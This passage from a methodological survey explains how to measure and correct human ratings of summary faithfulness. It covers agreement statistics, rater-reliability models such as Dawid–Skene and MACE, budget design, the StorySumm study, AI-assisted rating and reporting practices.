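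False alarms can cluster too. If each rater has a 55% chance of wrongly flagging any sentence in one tenth of the sound sentences, and a 5% chance for the rest, each rater's average false-alarm rate is still 10%. But the false-alarm rate by majority vote is 6%, compared with 3% if every sound sentence were equally likely to be flagged.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

On a rating scale, one person's 3 may be another's 4. This matters when raters score different summaries. For example, a harsh rater might score everything one point lower than a lenient one. If the harsh rater scores 80% of one system's summaries and 20% of an equally good system's, and the lenient rater scores the rest, the first system will appear 0.6 points worse.

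The usual correction is a z-score, which is a rater's score minus that rater's average, divided by that rater's standard deviation. If one rater gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems, with three raters for each translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a repeat study would agree with the direction of every significant difference in the first.

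Giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater helped most, roughly doubling this probability for English–German compared with unrestricted assignment. With this method, a harsh rater lowers every system's score alike. Z-scores helped modestly in studies that already assigned translations this way and more in studies that didn't, so the team recommends them only weakly.

Z-scores can also remove real differences. If one rater happens to receive the worst summaries, the correction raises those scores to the same average as everyone else's. Random assignment makes this unlikely if each rater scores enough summaries. Z-scores also lose the meaning of the original scale, so a team that wants to report that most summaries were "mostly accurate" should publish the uncorrected scores as well.

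### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Z-scores treat all raters as equally good, but statistical models can estimate each rater's reliability, even without gold ratings. The best-known method dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed it for combining doctors' diagnoses (*Truth Inference at Scale*, 2019). Their method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For pass/fail ratings, the matrix reduces to two numbers: the share of faulty summaries the rater catches and the share of sound ones the rater wrongly fails.

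The algorithm doesn't know which summaries are faulty or which raters are good, so it uses a guess about one to improve its guess about the other:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's two rates, and the overall share of faulty summaries, from that provisional truth.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each summary is faulty.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

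In the following invented example, raters A, B and C have each judged 200 summaries. F means fail and P means pass.

| A, B, C | Summaries | Majority vote | Probability of being faulty, first round | Probability of being faulty, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, F | 10 | Fail | 97% | 90% |
| F, F, P | 12 | Fail | 72% | 75% |
| F, P, F | 12 | Fail | 72% | 75% |
| F, P, P | 18 | Pass | 17% | 50% |
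| P, F, F | 10 | Fail | 54% | 10% |
| P, F, P | 28 | Pass | 9% | 4% |
| P, P, F | 28 | Pass | 9% | 4% |
| P, P, P | 82 | Pass | 1% | 1% |

A majority of the raters failed 44 of the 200 summaries (22%). Rater A failed 34 of these 44 (77.3%) and 18 of the other 156 (11.5%). Raters B and C each failed 32 of the 44 (72.7%) and 28 of the 156 (17.9%).

Now consider a summary that A passed and the others failed. For each possible truth, the algorithm multiplies its overall share by the probability of each rater's answer:

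faulty: 0.22 × 0.227 × 0.727 × 0.727 = 0.0264

sound: 0.78 × 0.885 × 0.179 × 0.179 = 0.0221

The probability that the summary is faulty is 0.0264 / (0.0264 + 0.0221), or 54%. In the next round it counts as 0.54 of a faulty summary and 0.46 of a sound one. That round changes the raters' estimated rates and lowers the probability to 42%, so the algorithm now classes the summary as sound, as A did, although the majority rated it faulty.

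The algorithm eventually settles on an estimate that 20% of summaries are faulty. It estimates that A catches 90% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, while B and C each catch 50% and wrongly flag 25%. For a summary that only B and C flag, the same calculation now gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 for faulty and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.045 for sound, so the probability that the summary contains an error is only 10%.

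The evidence for trusting A is that A agrees with B on 66% of summaries and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on only 60%. If the final estimates are right, 40 of the 200 summaries are faulty. Majority vote would catch 28 of them and wrongly fail 16 sound ones. Failing every summary with an estimated probability of at least 50% of being faulty would catch 36 and also wrongly fail 16.

Real ratings won't fit the model as exactly as these counts do, and in a real sample of 200, a six-point gap in agreement could be due to chance. The algorithm also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once we know the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls a simplification that has proved very useful. If B and C overlook the same hard errors, the algorithm will overestimate their accuracy and may treat A's correct objections as false alarms. Discussion can also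 lead raters to make the same mistakes, so a team should use ratings made beforehand.

With only two raters, many combinations of error rates fit the data equally well, so the algorithm needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two language models, starting it with 400 human gold ratings. A summarization team could use its qualification test in the same way.

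### How MACE differs

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a 2013 model by Hovy and colleagues. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) explains that the model assumes a rater either gives the true answer on an item or "spams", picking an answer out of personal habit. MACE estimates each rater's competence, which is how often they give the true answer, and what they pick otherwise. It then keeps all the raters but gives more weight to the competent ones.

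For pass/fail ratings, MACE can describe the same behaviour as Dawid–Skene. In MACE, Rater B above gives the true answer on 25% of summaries and otherwise says "fail" one time in three. The models differ when there are more than two possible answers. On a 1–5 scale, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 numbers for each rater and MACE only five, so MACE can work with fewer ratings. However, it can't describe a rater who often gives a 4 to a summary that deserves a 3 but never to one that deserves a 1, because in MACE a spammed answer doesn't depend on the true answer.

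*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) objects that MACE covers only spammers who always pick the same answer, not those who guess at random. MACE's definition does allow for spammers who choose evenly among all answers, so the objection makes more sense as a doubt about whether MACE detects random guessers in practice. Some teams exclude raters with low competence scores, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out spammers distorts the distribution of answers.

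These models help most when a study has many raters of very mixed quality. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) added artificial spammers to collections of pairwise comparisons. Several methods that estimate rater competence still performed well, while standard methods that weight all raters equally got much worse. With three trained raters, there is far less difference in quality to correct for, and a small study may not have enough ratings to estimate that difference well.

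### How reliability grows with the number of raters

Averaging several scores cancels some of the raters' individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single ratings of the same summaries, and k is the number of raters. The formula gives the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate groups of k raters. If r is 0.4, the result is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, for three raters and 2.4 / 3, or 0.8, for six.

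| Correlation between single ratings | Reliability with three raters | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 3 | 6 |

The benefit of adding raters shrinks quickly. At a correlation of 0.4 between raters, going from one rater to three adds 0.27 to reliability, while going from six to eight adds about 0.04. Better instructions can save a lot of money, because raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 halves the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.8.

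Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula by repeating a study. They twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 for single ratings from the two rounds and 0.940 for averages of 13. Given 0.574, the formula predicts 0.946 for averages of 13, which is very close to the measured value.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the scores people will use. They know of no similar formula for majority votes, so a team that combines yes/no answers this way has to repeat part of the study or estimate reliability by resampling.

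The formula assumes that new raters are like the existing ones. Six trained linguists and six people hired online won't produce the reliability predicted for twelve linguists. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which applies the formula to five AI judges from different companies, therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

### More summaries or more ratings for each?

A team that can pay for 300 ratings could collect one rating for each of 300 summaries or ratings from three people for each of 100. The better choice depends on whether the team needs to know how good each summary is or how good the system is on average.

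For a system's average score, more summaries are better. The average is uncertain because summaries differ in quality and because raters differ about the same summary. If all the ratings are independent, the variance of the average is:

(quality variance × k + rater variance) / total number of ratings

If the total number of ratings is fixed, collecting more than one rating per summary (k > 1) increases the standard error of the average score, because the team samples fewer summaries. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and two ratings of the same summary correlate at 0.4, so the quality variance is 0.4 and the rater variance is 0.6. The standard error is then 0.058 for 300 summaries with one rating each and 0.077 for 100 summaries with three. With three ratings per summary, the team would need 540 ratings to bring the standard error down to 0.058.

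Experiments support this. In their study of coherence and repetitiveness in news summaries, Steen and Markert simulated smaller studies with equal budgets by sampling from their full set of ratings. Designs with one rating per summary reproduced the full study's system scores at least as well as designs with three, and usually better. In Riley and colleagues' translation data, rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

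Raters can therefore disagree about single summaries and still compare systems reliably. Steen and Markert's raters reached an alpha of only 0.22 for coherence on the seven-point scale. But when the researchers repeatedly split the data into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.96. That correlation is based on only five sets of summaries, which differed clearly in quality, so closely matched systems would probably be harder to rank.

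Several ratings per summary are better when the scores of individual summaries matter. In a later doctoral thesis, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen warns that one rating per summary gives unreliable scores for individual summaries. Such scores are a poor basis for testing an automatic judge. One rating per summary also leaves no way to measure agreement between raters. A team comparing systems can measure it by collecting extra ratings for a random subset, as OpenAI did with its common pool of questions.

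### Budgets for matching human opinion

A recent line of research seems to contradict this advice by recommending far more ratings per item. It concerns how many ratings a team needs to show that one AI model matches human answers better than another. Its data are simulated, or resampled from ratings that are mostly about toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to datasets of human ratings, including ratings of tweets and social media comments. They simulated two models, one that gave answers from the same distribution as the human raters and one that gave slightly distorted answers. They then tested how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item so as to identify the worse model most reliably. When they compared average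 scores for each item, up to 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. When they only counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items worked better than more ratings per item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to answers that fall into categories. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 ratings per item. For one size of difference between the models, these were the smallest budgets that gave a significant result:

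| Ratings used | Matching the most common answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 in total, 1 per item | 1,000 in total, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 in total, 1 per item | 500 in total, 80 per item |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 in total, 2 per item | 1,000 in total, 140 per item |

If 60% of people find a comment toxic, one rating may be enough to test whether a model matches the majority view, but not whether it reproduces the 60–40 split. Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but this advice applies only to studies of the range of opinion.

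A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only about eight comments. That can be enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers are distorted in the same way on every item. A real summarizer might do well on news and badly on financial reports, and eight summaries would be weak evidence about either. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

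Both studies also treat ratings of different items as independent, although in practice one person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them, and found that ignoring this had made the results look too certain. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the total number of ratings needed for a significant result on the most common answer rose from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot safety, the number needed stayed at 5,000, but the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

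Steen and Markert's evidence is more relevant to most summarization studies because it comes from ratings of summaries and concerns which system people rate higher. The 2026 finding about tracking raters still applies to these studies, and Steen and Markert had found the same problem in summary ratings five years earlier.

### The total number of raters

"Three ratings per summary" can mean that the same three people rated everything or that 300 people each rated a few summaries. The two designs support very different conclusions. If two of the three people like one system's terse style, that system will score higher on summary after summary, and rating more summaries won't correct the bias.

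Standard significance tests, such as the t-test, assume that ratings are independent. To see what happens when they aren't, Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, using differences between raters estimated from their real data. Each study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary. A test at the usual 5% level should wrongly report a difference in 5% of such studies. It did so in about 40% with only three raters in total, and still in about 8% with 60.

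The size of the effect depends on how much raters differ in which systems they prefer. The 40% figure comes from crowd workers who judged coherence and repetitiveness in summaries by older neural systems. Trained raters who check facts may have weaker preferences, which would mean fewer false positives.

One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how harsh each rater is and which systems each rater favours. It accounts for this variation when testing for a difference between systems. The other is to divide the raters into separate groups. Steen and Markert had 20 groups of three, and each group judged all the summaries of five articles. Averaging each system's scores within a group gives 20 independent results per system, which simpler tests can compare. This doesn't work if the same three people judge everything, because each system then has only one independent result.

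Neither remedy makes up for having too few raters. In further simulations, the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply when only a few raters supplied the same total number of ratings. Few teams have adopted these methods. For the thesis, Steen looked at eight papers from two 2024 conferences that had used human raters to compare summarizers. Only one reported a significance test, and that test ignored differences between raters.

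The need for many raters conflicts with the need for well-trained ones, since most teams can't afford to train 60 people. A team with three experts can at least publish each expert's ranking of the systems. If all three prefer the same one of two systems, that is encouraging, but only weak evidence of what other experts would say. Even if experts overall were evenly divided, three would all pick the same system 25% of the time. At least six experts are needed to bring the chance of such a unanimous result below 5%.

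## Are ratings that agree also correct?

If three raters all pass the Harwick pool summary because none of them notices the false "unanimously", they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Kappa and alpha only compare raters with each other, so neither can detect an error that every rater misses. Similarly, the crowd workers who passed Zhang and colleagues' qualification test agreed well with each other but poorly with experts.

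Raters can agree and still be wrong, even on a task with definite answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The figure for BlackBerry was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people got it right. Two people picked at random would therefore agree about this figure 67% of the time, and 93% of those agreements would be on the wrong answer.

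### The StorySumm experiment

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, searched summaries of fiction for overlooked errors. They took 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, most of them under a page long, and had three language models summarize each one. Of the 96 summaries, 33 came from older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2) and 63 from newer ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3). Raters had to fail a summary if it misrepresented the story or added unsupported details, but ignore general comments about the story's themes.

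Fiction is a hard test because writers can mislead readers on purpose. In one story, a man spends Valentine's Day dreaming of a woman and repeating that her heart is his. When she arrives, he cuts out her heart and eats it. One summary says that he "dreams of finding love", which sounds right to anyone who read the opening as romantic.

The researchers first compared sources of raters. Four people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and four from the freelancing site Upwork gave each summary a yes/no rating, and a summary passed if at least three of the four approved it. The Mechanical Turk group passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork group 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%. These percentages appear to cover only the 33 summaries by older models, because the researchers' pass rate for all 96 was 55%. The counts would then be 32, 21 and 15. Raters who pass nearly everything will also have high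 percent agreement, so that measure alone could have made the Mechanical Turk workers look like the best choice.

The team hired three Upwork raters for the main ratings. To qualify, they had to correctly label every sentence of a four-sentence summary that contained one invented detail and one sentence of commentary. The three then judged all 96 summaries sentence by sentence and gave a written reason for each failure. A summary failed if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.

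This protocol combined screening, narrow questions and justifications, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.85. The raters agreed less about errors than that figure suggests, although many studies would have treated the labels as the truth because of it. The raters passed 63.5% of the summaries, and in 21 of the 35 that failed, no sentence was flagged by all three raters. Raters could also label a sentence as commentary, and easy agreement on that label may have raised kappa.

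### What three protocols found

The team then judged the same summaries in two other ways. In the expert protocol, three of the researchers rated each summary as a whole before seeing anyone else's labels. All three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, so any two of them agreed about 64% of the time. Their kappa was 0.27. They discussed every disagreement until they reached a joint verdict, and the process took about ten hours.

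In the third protocol, GPT-4 proposed several possible errors in each summary and had to name at least one, even if the summary seemed faithful. Three new Upwork raters read these proposals, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each, and then judged the summary. Their kappa was 0.23.

To build a merged list, the team accepted every failure from the first two protocols. It checked the failures from the third by hand and removed those based on errors that were not real. By this list, only 36 of the 96 summaries (37.5%) are faithful.

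| Protocol | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries failed | Failures on the merged list | Found by this protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork raters, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Experts, with discussion | 0.27 (before discussion) | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| Upwork raters with GPT-4's proposals | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 6 |

(The counts in the third and fourth columns follow from the published percentages.)

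The protocol with the highest agreement missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, so someone choosing a protocol by kappa would have picked the one that found the fewest. This doesn't mean that agreement is bad, because that protocol's kappa is for sentences and the other two are for whole summaries, which are harder to agree on.

Raters under all three protocols found errors in the same 20 summaries, mostly about central events. Errors found under only one protocol tend to be small. The sentence-by-sentence raters noticed that a summary called a male narrator "her". Only the raters with GPT-4's help noticed the error in a summary where a man turns a goddess down and calls her a Karen, when in the story his husband insults her. Such errors are obvious once someone points them out, so it is hard to explain the misses as differences of opinion.

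The merged list also has weaknesses. The first two protocols have no false alarms on it only because the team accepted all their failures. The researchers checked the third protocol's failures themselves, and their own verdicts were already on the list. A more neutral check would have mixed failures from all three protocols and given them to new judges who didn't know which protocol each came from.

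The list may also be incomplete. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and we can use the same method to estimate how many unfaithful summaries everyone missed. The experts failed 24 of the 35 summaries that the first Upwork group had failed, or 69%. They failed 43 summaries in all. If that was 69% of all the unfaithful summaries, the total is about 63, close to the 60 on the list. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and an error subtle enough to escape one group is likely to escape the other.

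### How the labels changed the judges' scores

Researchers use human labels to test automatic judges, so errors in the labels distort those tests. Subbiah and colleagues scored several judges from 2023 and 2024 against both sets of labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

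| Judge | Against the first Upwork labels | Against the merged list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, one yes/no question | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4, one yes/no question | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| FABLES (GPT-4 checks one claim at a time) | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| The three experts | 68.7% | 85.8% |

The best automatic judge seemed almost as good as the experts when measured against the first labels, but it was 20 points behind them on the merged list. Many of the experts' correct objections had counted as false alarms under the first labels. The experts' 85.8% is somewhat inflated, though, because the merged list includes failures that they found themselves.

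FABLES' balanced accuracy barely changed, but 78% of the summaries it passed were faithful according to the first labels and only 51% according to the merged list. A developer who had used it to filter out unfaithful summaries would have expected about one in five of those that passed to be unfaithful, but about half were.

### When a model proposes the errors

Raters found 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries through GPT-4's proposals, but the proposals also led them to fail 15 of the 36 faithful ones. In one story, a woman named Margaret curses the narrator's father. GPT-4 flagged as a possible error the summary's claim that the narrator was a victim of the curse, and raters agreed because the father was its target. But the narrator says that Margaret "cursed me to this life", so the summary was correct.

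Raters wrongly failed 14 of the 28 faithful summaries by newer models, compared with one of the eight by older models. The protocol becomes less useful as summaries improve, because GPT-4 has to propose an error even when there is none. If only one summary in ten were unfaithful, raters with the same overall error rates would correctly fail 83 of every 1,000 summaries and wrongly fail 375. Letting GPT-4 answer "no error found" would probably lead to fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

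The form of the help matters too. On the 33 summaries by older models, the team also showed four Upwork raters critiques by Claude, which gave an overall verdict on each summary. Four unaided raters had caught 12 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and wrongly failed none. The group with Claude's critiques caught nine and wrongly failed three. Both groups passed 21 summaries, so comparing only their pass rates would have missed the difference. The groups are too small to show how harmful such critiques are, but Claude's clearly didn't help here.

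OpenAI got better results with critiques two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries that focus on one aspect of a text. Raters then listed every flaw they could find, either without help or with up to eight of the model's critiques. They found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries with the critiques and 54% without them, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with the critiques and 5.6 without.

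Those figures alone could mean that the critiques led raters to report flaws that weren't there. To test this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without (±5 points each). The writers also judged the raters' other criticisms and found 71% of them valid when raters had critiques and 73% when they didn't.

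This is a controlled comparison with a known right answer, so it is good evidence that the critiques made raters more accurate at finding errors. Even with help, though, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They also made more criticisms overall, and since the share that were valid stayed stable, the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary by a rough calculation from the published averages. A team that fails a summary for any criticism would need to check the criticisms first.

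### Accuracy or shared influence?

Showing all raters the same suggestion can raise agreement in two ways. It may point them to something in the source that they had overlooked, or they may simply adopt it. The two effects differ when the suggestion is wrong, because raters who use it only as a pointer to the source should then do no worse than without it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared raters' judgements with gold labels. The raters used the web to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Separate groups worked without AI help or with one of nine kinds of it. The main results concern 280 sentences that the AI rated with low confidence, and its ratings of these were right only 60.5% of the time.

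Without help, raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had rated correctly and 61.5% of those it had rated incorrectly. Seeing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together raised their accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but lowered it significantly where the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong (64.0%). Raters who read quotations make the judgment themselves and can notice when the quotations don't support the AI's conclusion.

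In a later round, raters from the same pool were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Krishna and colleagues' skilled raters likewise gained no accuracy from highlighted source passages. A team with trained raters therefore has less to gain from such help and should test it on them before adopting it.

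*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a more subjective task. In the experiment, 410 raters labeled themes, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, the share of them that all five raters also chose rose from 8% to 38%. Raters felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster.

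The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Its labels matched those of raters who had seen its suggestions with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for unaided raters. The experiment had no independent correct answers, so it can't show which labels were better. But a team that tests an automatic judge on labels from people who saw its verdicts is partly comparing the judge with itself.

Showing raters only the reasoning, without the verdict, may weaken this influence. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had raters label 500 remarks from conversations for sentiment and for whether they expressed an opinion. The raters then read a language model's explanation of each remark, without the model's label, and could change their answers. Average kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion.

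The paper introduces a measure called the *Annotator Effort Proxy*:

Annotator Effort Proxy = number of revised labels / total number of labels

The score was 0.74% for sentiment and 1.05% for opinion. The paper warns against using it to measure time or effort, despite its name, because it only counts changed answers. A rater who rereads everything carefully and changes nothing scores zero.

So few revisions could hardly have produced such large gains unless nearly all the remarks had the same label. Changing 0.74% of the labels can raise the average agreement between pairs of raters by at most 1.5 percentage points. For an increase that small to raise kappa from 0.76 to 0.98, about 97% of the sentiment labels would have to be the same. Raw agreement would then have risen only from about 98.4% to 99.9%, and the gain in kappa would come from a few remarks.

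Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that raters weren't just following the model, because they changed few labels and the changes went in both directions. This rules out a general drift towards, say, "positive", but explanations could still have pushed everyone towards "positive" on one remark and "negative" on the next. The study had no control group that reconsidered its labels without explanations, and no correct answers to check the labels against. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may have given raters a shared bias.

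Different language models can also make the same mistakes. In one StorySumm story, a visitor speaks to the ghost of a mother who had been cruel in life. Summaries by Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 all presented the conversation as a fond one. A model that misinterprets the story in the same way won't propose this as an error, and raters who rely on its proposals may not look for errors it missed.

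### Testing accuracy without relying on agreement

In the simplest test of whether raters are correct, researchers plant errors in some summaries, leave others unchanged, and count how many errors raters catch and how often they object to correct text. The result depends on which errors the researchers plant.

Beck and colleagues prepared all of their "AI" suggestions by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made. Raters caught 82% of the misspelled figures and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A test of only misspelled figures would have greatly overstated how well these raters catch errors.

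Planting errors also let Beck and colleagues detect an effect that agreement figures could have hidden. They randomly required half of the people to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so it missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). We would expect this when only a failing mark takes extra work. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell from it how many errors people would have caught without them.

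In an expert audit, specialists recheck a sample of finished ratings. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used language models to choose which ratings to recheck. Four models, including GPT-4, relabelled examples from existing datasets. Where their labels differed from the originals, two of the researchers acted as experts and judged the examples without seeing either label. In a sample of 160 summaries, the models' labels differed from 63 of the original faithfulness labels, and the experts found 27 of those originals wrong, or 16.9% of the sample. The experts' verdicts were also open to dispute. Across all the datasets in the study, agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

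The corrected labels changed the ranking of nine automatic judges. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth, presumably because it had learned some of their errors. But the audit favoured the language models, because the experts rechecked only labels that differed from the models' joint answer. Every correction changed a label to that answer, and errors that the models shared with the original raters stayed in the data.

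A fair audit therefore also needs a random sample of undisputed ratings, especially passes. The sample has to be fairly large. If experts recheck 100 randomly chosen passes and find no errors, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong, which is half the error rate that Ding and colleagues found in leading models' sentences before anyone rated them.

Merged error lists, like StorySumm's, cost more but include errors that one group of experts would miss. In StorySumm, the experts missed 17 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Merging works best when the protocols differ in who rates and how, since similar groups tend to miss the same errors. Any group can report an error, and the reports are then checked, so each group should record where the error is and why it is one.

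### When disagreement is legitimate

All these tests assume that there is a right answer. Relevance may have several, since one Harwick resident may care about the free bus and another about the narrow vote. Schroeder and colleagues note that some traditions of qualitative research seek out such differences. In their experiment, GPT-4's suggestions made one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appear in 19 excerpts instead of four. An analyst using those labels would have drawn a different conclusion about what mattered to the community.

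For ratings of relevance, a team can report how many raters chose each answer and which kinds of reader they represent. It can still check for plain mistakes, such as a rater marking a summary down for omitting a detail that the summary includes.

The argument is much weaker for faithfulness. The council's vote was 5–4 no matter who reads the article, so if four out of five raters accept the word "unanimously" in a summary, those four have missed an error, and the summary is not 80% faithful. Treating their answers as a valid perspective would hide the mistakes that a faithfulness study is supposed to find.

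Some faithfulness questions are open to interpretation. One StorySumm summary describes a terrier named Tomorrow. In the story, the dog believes this is his name because a girl told him, "I'll see you tomorrow." The experts counted the summary as unfaithful because readers can tell that he misunderstood her. A rater who judged it faithful may have missed the misunderstanding or thought it fair to tell the story from the dog's point of view.

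To find out whether a disagreement is an oversight, the team can show the rater the passage and ask again. If the rater then sees an error, the team should correct the label. If careful raters still differ after rereading the passage, the team should add a rule to the guidelines or label the summary "ambiguous". Subbiah and colleagues instead removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it makes summaries of fiction look easier to judge than they are.

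## Can other teams repeat these evaluations?

Planted errors and expert audits test one group of raters. A different team can also check an evaluation by repeating it with new raters. If the two teams disagree about which system is better, the first result may have depended on who did the rating. But the second team can only repeat the evaluation if it knows what the first one did, and most papers leave out much of that.

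### What papers report

Before running their experiments on unit-by-unit rating, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested systems on long summaries. People rated the long summaries in only 44 of them. Of these, 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how much the raters agreed. Nine gave details of the instructions or the rating form, and two released the individual ratings. When the team emailed researchers for their ratings, some replied that they had lost access to them or couldn't share them for compliance reasons.

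*Illusions of the Gold Standard* covers 284 more recent papers, from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. Five people read them and looked for 20 details of how each team had collected its ratings. A language model extracted some of the same details from about 1,900 papers from 2023 to 2025. The papers deal with many kinds of long machine-written text, such as dialogue and stories, and only 26 of the 284 are about summarization.

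| Detail | Share of the 284 papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Picture or code of the rating form | 28% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot round | 22% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 10% |
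| Power analysis | 0% |

The median study had three raters. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement between raters. Of those that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% took an average and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. No team reported a power analysis, a calculation made before a study of how many ratings it needs to detect a difference of a given size. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040 items.

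These are reporting rates, and some of the 78% of teams that reported no steps to ensure quality will have trained their raters without mentioning it. But the readers gave credit for any information about a detail, however brief, so even a paper with full credit might not contain enough to repeat the study. The median paper reported seven of the 20 details. The survey puts the expected number at about 15 or 16, since not every detail applies to every study.

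Reporting seems better than in the earlier survey, where 12 of 33 papers with several raters (36%) gave an agreement figure. But the two surveys covered different tasks and used different standards. Small differences in the newer figures mean little, because the readers' agreement was measured on only five papers, and the newer survey reports it as 81% in one place and 73% in another for the same yes/no questions.

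### One evaluation, two repeats

The ReproHum project organizes laboratories to repeat published human evaluations of language systems. In 2023, two of them repeated a 2022 evaluation by Lin and colleagues, which covered summaries of 100 Chinese customer-service chats. Each chat had one summary of the customer's side and one of the agent's. Lin and colleagues had modified two neural models, PGN and BERT, so that the summary of one speaker could draw on what the other had said. Three raters compared the summaries with human-written ones and scored them sentence by sentence, from 0 to 2, for informativeness, lack of redundancy and fluency. All three rated the same ten chats, and each then rated 30 more.

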